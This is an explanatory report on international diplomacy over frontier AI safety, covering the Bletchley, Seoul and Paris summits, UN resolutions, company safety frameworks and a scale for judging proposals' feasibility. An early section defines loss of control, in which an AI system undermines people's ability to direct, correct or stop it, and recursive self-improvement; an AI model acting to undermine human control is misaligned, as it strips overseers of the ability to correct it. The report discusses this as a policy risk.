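# International diplomacy on frontier AI safety: the Paris and New Delhi summits, the United Nations, and the proposals governments now discuss

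## The forums, and how to judge whether a proposal has become feasible

International diplomacy on frontier AI safety is the attempt by governments to agree on how to handle the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It took its present form in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Governments have since met at summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), all outside the United Nations. They have also raised the subject in the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, and in the 15-member UN Security Council. Britain now wants to bring it to the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency it takes over in 2027. The proposals under discussion range from modest ones, such as a system for reporting accidents, to a treaty that would forbid some kinds of AI.

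### What governments are trying to agree on

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, whereas a chess program does only one. Rules for frontier AI are hard to draft because the models that count as frontier today will not count in a few years. Some existing rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. A threshold based on training does not include that additional computing power.

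Two dangers come up repeatedly in the talks. The first is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions: the system can undermine human control, it tends to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the chance. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

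The other danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. The term has a broad and a narrow sense. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how AI systems at leading companies already help build the next generation, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which a British government body published on 30 November 2026, reserves the term for the end point, when the whole process runs without human intervention. The institute says companies have not reached this point, since people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A government's promise to "prevent recursive self-improvement" could therefore mean stopping something companies do every day or preventing something that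 has not happened yet.

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for states to agree on four "guardrails", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should also be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Some of these guardrails are much easier to meet than others. Companies could start reporting incidents next month if governments told them to. But nobody can yet guarantee the first guardrail, because researchers cannot reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, as Bengio and colleagues found in their review. States can endorse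 it as an aim, but a company could not prove that it had complied.

### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Most governments have no frontier developers to regulate. Of the notable AI models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to the count that Bengio and colleagues cite. Hospitals, banks and schools worldwide rely on a small number of these models, so one fault can harm many countries at once, including countries that had no say in how the developer tested the model. A strict national law can also drive a firm to a laxer country, and conflicting national standards split the market.

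Competition makes this worse. A company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments have much the same concern about rival countries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others that move faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once one state loosens its rules to get ahead, others may follow, and safety standards fall everywhere. It also disputes that the first state becomes more secure, since looser rules add to the dangers all states face.

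How hard this is to solve depends on what the states want. If each of two rivals would hold back as long as it could be sure the other was doing the same, an agreement with good means of checking compliance would solve much of the problem. If each would rather race ahead while the other holds back, the agreement also needs penalties or rewards that make holding back the better choice. Governments seldom say which of these describes them, and they may not know.

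Coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list the loss of national sovereignty, fewer chances for countries to try out different rules, and negotiations that drag on. Governments also face what they call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The case for international rules can become a reason to do less at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek common safeguards abroad before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. The argument for cross-border rules does not require that order. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, coordination requires only attention to the gaps between countries' rules, not identical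 rules everywhere, and a country can pass its own law while it negotiates.

### What each forum can do

The forums differ in who takes part, in whether their texts create legal duties, and in how easily one state can stop them.

| Text | Who agrees to it | Legal force | What one unwilling state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | The governments that endorse it | None | Stay out; the text stands for the others |
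| General Assembly resolution | UN members, one vote each | A recommendation to states | Call a vote and lose it |
| Security Council decision | At least nine of 15 members, with no permanent member opposed | Binds all UN members | Veto it, if it is a permanent member |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Binds those states | Stay out, and remain free of its duties |
| G20 communiqué | G20 members, by consensus | None | Withhold consent |

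A summit declaration is the quickest of these to produce, because the host can draft it in a few months and no parliament has to approve it. A government that breaks its commitments faces only embarrassment. Declarations can still have practical results when the signatories fund something, as they did with the scientific review that came out of the Bletchley summit.

The General Assembly has 193 members and, as the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* explains, it makes recommendations to states. Most questions need a simple majority, but recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds. Members usually negotiate beforehand and adopt most resolutions by consensus, without a vote. Consensus means only that no state objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, so a consensus resolution can be weaker evidence of support than one that passed by recorded vote with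 a few states opposed. The Assembly cannot order a country to license AI companies, but it approves the UN's budget and can set up new UN bodies, so it can create and fund a panel of scientists.

Only the Security Council can impose a legal duty on every UN member at once. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Except on procedural matters, Article 27 requires nine votes for a decision, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Any one of the five can therefore veto a resolution, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Security Council* explains. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. This arrangement is awkward for frontier AI because the United States and China, where developers built nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024, both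 hold a veto. The Council can also hold debates, which are not binding.

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept it as law. In many countries this takes a vote in parliament, and a leader's signature alone is not usually enough. Negotiators who cannot settle the details may begin with a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves the specific duties to later protocols. Both routes are slow compared with AI development. Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. A treaty has to go through that domestic process in many countries.

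The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its communiqués have no more legal force than a summit declaration, but it is an attractive forum because it includes both the United States and China and is far smaller than the General Assembly. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on safeguards against loss of control, but that it needs the support of both countries. Members customarily act by consensus, but at Johannesburg in November 2025 they adopted a declaration even though the United States had boycotted the meeting. They could adopt a communiqué on frontier AI without the United States in the same way, but it would leave out the government with authority over most of the leading developers.

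### The Overton window, and why diplomacy needs another version

In the study of domestic politics, the Overton window is a well-known way to describe which proposals stand a chance. In the mid-1990s Joseph Overton, a senior vice president at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, wanted to show donors how an organisation that casts no votes can still influence the law. As the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025) recounts, he arranged the options on any issue along a line, from the least government interference to the most. At any given time only a stretch of that line, the window, is open to politicians, and those who support something outside it risk a backlash from voters. The edges of the window depend less on what politicians privately prefer than on "what they believe they can support and still win re-election", a definition quoted in the Christian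 Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*.

The window can shift, widen or narrow. The Mackinac Center gives the example of drunk driving, which Americans treated leniently a few decades ago. In 1980 Candace Lightner, whose daughter had died in a crash, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving and lobbied for tougher laws. It took decades, but all 50 states now have strict penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

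Parts of this apply to diplomacy, since each government has its own domestic window that campaigners and events can move. But in a legislature, the majority can pass a law that binds everyone. States have no common electorate, and outside the Security Council they are not bound by rules they refuse. Some states' refusals also matter much more than others'. If 190 governments accepted a limit on training frontier models but the United States and China did not, the limit would apply to very few of the models it was meant for. Judging whether a proposal is feasible therefore requires knowing which states have not accepted it, as well as how many have.

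Overton's model does not account for bargaining, in which negotiators who need everyone's consent often get it by softening the wording. If campaigners ask for mandatory incident reports and a declaration "encourages" companies to share information, governments have accepted a voluntary version, but the mandatory one is no more feasible than before.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) forecasts that rapid progress may become politically feasible for the large powers only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. But a crisis could instead push states towards secrecy and faster national programmes.

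### A five-step scale

A simple scale helps to keep track of how far a proposal has travelled:

1. Outside advocacy: only people outside government argue for it.
2. Official speech: a government or a UN leader argues for it.
3. Group text: a group of states writes it into a text.
4. Universal text: a forum of all or nearly all states adopts it.
5. Operation: states or institutions put it into practice.

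The idea of a regular scientific assessment of AI for governments went through these steps, with the fifth coming before the fourth. In 2023 technologists and academics called for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science (step 1). Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, took up the idea in a speech that October (step 2), and a week later the governments at Bletchley agreed to commission a report (step 3). Its first full edition came out in January 2025, so the idea was working in practice (step 5) before any universal forum had adopted it. The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in August 2025 (step 4). The second edition of the Bletchley report followed in February 2026, and the UN panel delivered its first report that July. Both editions of the Bletchley report drew on advice from nominees of more than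 30 countries and international organisations.

Proposals can evidently skip a step and return to it later. This one also advanced easily because it required little of anyone. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and their findings don't oblige any company or government to change its conduct. A proposal to license developers or halt some kinds of research would meet much more resistance at every step.

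Attention alone does not move a proposal up this scale. If thirty foreign ministers speak about an AI treaty and the meeting ends without a text, the treaty is still at step 2. Burnham's four guardrails, which he hopes the G20 will adopt as a "Manchester Compact", were also at step 2 as a package in early December 2026, because a prime minister had called for them but no group of states had yet agreed to the compact. A proposal can also reach a high step and still be unwise or ineffective.

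Proposals can also become less feasible, as when voters replace the government that sponsored an idea or a summit drops a phrase that the previous one included. An example from another field is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear test explosions. The General Assembly adopted it in 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but it takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after the vote, the treaty is still not in force, although the monitoring stations that would detect a violation are operating.

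## 2023 and 2024: Bletchley, Seoul and the first General Assembly texts

In the spring of 2023, campaigners and some of the companies building frontier AI made the first widely heard requests for international action on it. Governments took up parts of these requests, usually in a milder form.

### What outsiders asked for in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

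More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading company paused, and no government ordered one to. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom". In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), his institute noted that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. The institute credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. That claim is hard to test, because ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter and was drawing politicians' attention anyway.

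In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to ensure their products were safe before release, secure their models and earn public trust, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The list of companies later grew to 15. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The first round applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, so it did not cover what the companies were already selling.

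A shorter text followed the pause letter on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The statement named no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, and governments were free to choose their own response. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that June that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, supported global regulation of AI safety. He announced that Britain would host a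 summit on the subject.

The most specific institutional proposal came from the AI company OpenAI. According to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), OpenAI said that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said on 12 June that he was "favorable to the idea", but VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported his caveat that only the UN's member states could create such an agency. He could appoint advisers himself, and did so in October, a few months after the Security Council first met on AI. In the United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary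 Progress for Humanity*, he called the new High-level Advisory Body on AI "the starting point".

### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The group included the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Russia and most other UN members did not endorse the declaration.

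In the declaration's best-known passage, the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might not do what people want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration does not use the word "extinction", but in it 28 governments endorsed a version of the idea that AI might escape human control. Six months earlier, that idea had been confined mostly to researchers and company executives.

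They promised much less than that language might suggest. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country, while recognising that their approaches could differ. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for testing. The text does not impose a pause, require companies to get a licence before training a model, or create a new agency. The most concrete result was the scientific review that Bengio later chaired.

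China's participation mattered because China was also building the technology, and without it the declaration would have come only from the United States and its friends. The invitation was controversial in Britain, where former prime minister Liz Truss had urged Sunak to withdraw it. China's signature showed that Beijing and Washington could accept the same description of the danger, though the declaration did not require either to change anything.

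On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and several companies made a separate agreement, without China, that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States had both just announced AI safety institutes that could do such tests. By late April 2024, three of four major developers that had agreed to give the British institute access to their systems had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

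*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper the British government prepared for the summit, also revived the idea of a pause in a different form. It set out practices for companies' safety policies, including fixing risk thresholds in advance, deciding which protections each threshold would require, and being ready to pause development or deployment if those protections were not in place. The March letter had asked every company to stop at once for a fixed period, whereas under the British version each company would stop only if its own tests showed a danger it could not handle. This was far easier for the industry to accept, and it became the main business of the next summit.

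### Seoul and the company commitments

The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024 with a virtual session for leaders. According to the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to the resulting text: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China did not sign, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes. The other signatories were all allies or close partners of the United States, so the Seoul Declaration is weaker evidence of what rivals could accept than the Bletchley Declaration.

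A Chinese company, Zhipu AI of Beijing, was among the sixteen developers that agreed to the summit's other main text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). Four more developers had joined by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that month, with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds.

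A threshold usually describes something a model can do. One of Anthropic's, for instance, is the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help in making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Under the commitments, each company was to choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It was also to explain how it had chosen them and make it possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. The companies could change their approach, including the promise to halt, if they publicly explained why.

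METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories as of March 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

| Signatories | Framework published by March 2025 | No framework by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
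| The four that joined later | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM and Samsung also published documents, but METR lists them separately. IBM's summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's dealt with AI that runs on devices. The number that met the deadline may be lower than 12, because the xAI text that METR links to is a draft dated 20 February, ten days after the Paris summit opened. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and asked whether each of the original 16 had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Ten had not, including Meta and xAI. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

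Some of the published frameworks left out the central promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in seven. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI did not contain conditions for halting development, although all five companies had signed a text that did.

Late in 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al.) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause,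 which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its commitments.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had no framework in November 2025. Outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute later found that four companies that had published frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is an advocacy group and chose reviewers who share many of its concerns, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new versions of the published policies.

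The commitments did influence later law. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework, and that a California law requires large frontier developers to publish one. The California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The Seoul summit showed that governments could get companies to write safety policies without a treaty, but it gave no one the power to enforce those policies.

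### A network of safety institutes

In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration also agreed that their governments' AI safety bodies should work together. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced a network of these institutes at the summit. Its membership changed before it first met. Italy and Germany had signed the statement and were candidates, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the United States confirmed in September that the last initial place would go to Kenya, which had not signed.

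The institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They can compare tests and develop common methods, so that a company does not face a different examination in each country. The network had no authority to stop a release. It also did not include China, so shared methods of testing models were being developed without one of the two countries that built most of them. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* remarked on China's absence because China had been at Bletchley.

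### Two General Assembly resolutions

China took part in the General Assembly, as did more than 160 countries that had not been at Bletchley. Many of those countries worried more about having no access to frontier models than about losing control of them.

The United States led the first resolution, 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. According to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, more than 120 other states backed the text. Members resolved to narrow the gaps in access to AI between and within countries and to respect human rights throughout the design and use of AI systems. They also called on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and they encouraged channels for users and outsiders to report AI incidents.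 These were early, soft versions of a red line and of incident reporting, since the resolution did not ban any system or create an office to receive the reports.

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). In UN usage, capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology. The resolution's preamble mentions sharing knowledge and transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that protects companies from having to give technology away. More than 140 states sponsored the resolution, with American support. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role". He also attacked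 a rule that Washington had just proposed to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

Each power had backed the other's resolution within four months. That is evidence of goodwill on access and development, where neither was giving up an advantage. Neither resolution repeats Bletchley's language about catastrophic harm or distinguishes frontier models from AI in general. Both apply only to the "non-military domain". If they had covered military use, the sponsors could hardly have avoided a vote, because the major powers were not ready to accept limits on how their armed forces use AI.

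Military AI went through a separate process, in which states did vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, but did not ban any weapons. Separating the civil and military processes is convenient for negotiators but a problem for frontier AI, because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model.

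### What the Advisory Body recommended, and what it held back

Guterres's advisers published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The 39 members came from governments, universities, civil society and companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They looked at seven recent initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of them, while only seven countries were party to all. The exclusion of so many countries was the strongest argument for giving the UN a role, and it applied to the summits too.

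The body made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a twice-yearly dialogue between governments on AI policy;
- an exchange to bring together work on technical standards;
- a network of centres for training and capacity-building;
- a global fund for countries that lack computing power and other resources;
- a framework for governing AI training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

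None of these bodies would have power over a company or a state. The members had also considered an international AI agency that could monitor developers, verify compliance and enforce rules, much as OpenAI had proposed the year before, but they decided not to recommend one at that stage. They wrote that states might need such an institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The possible triggers they named included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. They also raised the possibility of pooling research, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, as part of a bargain in which states would accept enforceable red lines in return for a share of the benefits.

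The advisers acknowledged that AI systems are fast and hard to inspect, so a response that begins only when the threat is visible may come too late. They hoped that regular scientific assessments would give enough warning. That depends on scientists recognising the triggers in time and on governments acting when they do, and in 2024 there was little evidence on either point.

### The Global Digital Compact

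Governments adopted part of this programme within days. The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly approved on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, committed members to establishing a scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance. For the proposed fund, governments only asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. They left the panel's size, the method of choosing its members and the timing of the dialogue to further negotiation.

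The Global Digital Compact covers internet access, data, human rights online and digital skills as well as AI, so it is a poor measure of how much states cared about frontier risks. In the Pact for the Future itself, members agreed to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of military AI.

The Assembly adopted the whole package without a vote, after Russia tried at the last moment to add a paragraph against UN interference in states' domestic affairs. Members voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The dispute was about the Pact as a whole rather than AI, but it suggests how some states might resist an agency with inspectors.

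### Standing at the end of 2024

On the five-step scale, from outside advocacy (1) to operation (5), the main proposals stood as follows.

| Proposal | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause for all developers | 1 | No government adopted it |
| Halting when a risk crosses a company's own threshold | 3, and partly 5 | Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments; some companies had published frameworks |
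| Government testing of models before release | 3, and partly 5 | Safety institutes were at work, but access depended on the companies |
| UN scientific panel | Between 3 and 4 | The compact promised a panel but did not create it |
| Incident reporting | 4, as encouragement only | Resolution 78/265 |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | 2 | Guterres was favourable; his advisers did not recommend it |
| Treaty on frontier AI | 1 | Campaigners wanted one; no group of states had begun negotiations |

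The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that month. It requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but gives them considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies. It does not cover national defence or limit the training of frontier models.

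## February 2025: the Paris summit

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired it. The first two summits had dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier AI. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, energy and AI in the public interest. About 60 governments endorsed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

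### Why France changed the name

France wanted to attract investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for European AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies extreme risks from technology, describes this in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for RUSI, a London security think tank. A meeting about catastrophe would have been an awkward place for such announcements. *5 Notes from the Big Paris A I Summit* (2025), a New York Times report, describes the upbeat tone as partly a deliberate choice by Macron and his aides. Anne Bouverot, his special envoy, criticised "exaggerated fears" about AI in her opening remarks.

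Some participants hoped the wider agenda would restrain the industry. Two of the delegates, Kak and Myers West, lead the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of big technology companies. They saw the summit as an attempt to interrupt years of AI "boosterism" and promote technology that serves the public, but they feared that talk of an arms race would displace those aims.

The French widened the agenda before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months before the summit, according to Singh and Verdier in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group's work ranged from technical standards to ethics guidelines. The Seoul summit had also broadened its agenda slightly by adding innovation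 and inclusivity to its discussion of safety, as European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* notes. American pressure may have affected the final wording, but it does not explain the programme's breadth.

### The Paris statement beside the Bletchley Declaration

Governments endorsed a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories. The statement has six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and better coordination between international bodies.

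| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No equivalent |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | No equivalent |
| Specific dangers | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Risks to "information integrity" |
| Frontier developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Governments "note" the companies' voluntary commitments |
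| What is urgent | Understanding and addressing the risks of frontier models | Narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity |
| What comes next | More safety summits and a shared science of risk | Further AI meetings, and the UN panel and dialogue promised in the Global Digital Compact |

The Paris text still used the word "safe", and its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety. They also wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", a phrase that internet companies use for their work against fraud, abuse and harmful content. But the text did not mention that any government feared losing control of AI or thought it could help someone build a biological weapon.

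Officials had settled most of the wording before leaders arrived. On 7 February, EU officials sent member governments the text "to be adopted" in Paris (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk (the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity), AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final statement covers the environment and the UN but omits existential risk, which the French hosts needed little persuading to leave out.

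The Bletchley Declaration still stands, because no government withdrew its endorsement. But the group in Paris, which was twice as large, did not repeat the declaration's warning.

### Who endorsed it, and who refused

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement on the day, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The French presidency left it open for more signatures, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later reported 64 signatories, including the Vatican. China was among them, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). China had not signed the Seoul Declaration nine months earlier, so in Paris it was again signing a summit text, although this one required nothing difficult of it.

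The United States gave no immediate explanation for its refusal, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials objected to phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". Such an objection would fit the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes and climate policy, but this explanation is an inference from press reports, not a stated reason.

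A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, denied that Britain was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*). Five months later, a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the House of Lords the same explanation and added that Britain had signed the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

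The British explanation is plausible, since the text contains almost nothing on security. But a vague statement commits nobody to anything, and a government that wanted more could have signed and then asked for more, as governments usually do. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement Britain disagreed with. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged the country's standing. The Law Gazette observed that the two governments had apparently refused for contrary reasons, Britain because it found the text too weak and the United States because it disliked the whole direction of international regulation.

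### Vance's speech

Vice-President JD Vance set out the American position on 11 February (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and made four main points: American AI should remain the world standard, heavy regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", AI should be free of ideological bias, and it should help workers rather than replace them.

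Vance objected to regulation partly because of its cost to small firms. He said they face endless legal costs under the EU's data protection law, and that some simply block European users. Large companies can afford to comply, he argued, so when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the incumbent. Some foreign governments were considering tighter rules for American technology companies, and Vance said the United States "cannot and will not accept" this. He also told Europeans that AI needs reliable power stations and chip factories, and warned other countries against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian governments.

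He still wanted international rules, but ones that foster AI rather than strangle it, and he invited other countries to follow the American model if it suited them. Near the end, he added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

Vance's point about incumbents is worth taking seriously, because leading AI companies had asked for regulation, and costly rules can protect established firms from new competitors. But his examples came from data protection and online content, while the proposals from Bletchley and Seoul concerned the few companies that build the most powerful models. Testing those models for dangerous biological knowledge would cost most start-ups nothing. Vance also did not argue that the severe risks were small. He judged delay to be the greater danger, and better evidence on risk might change that judgement.

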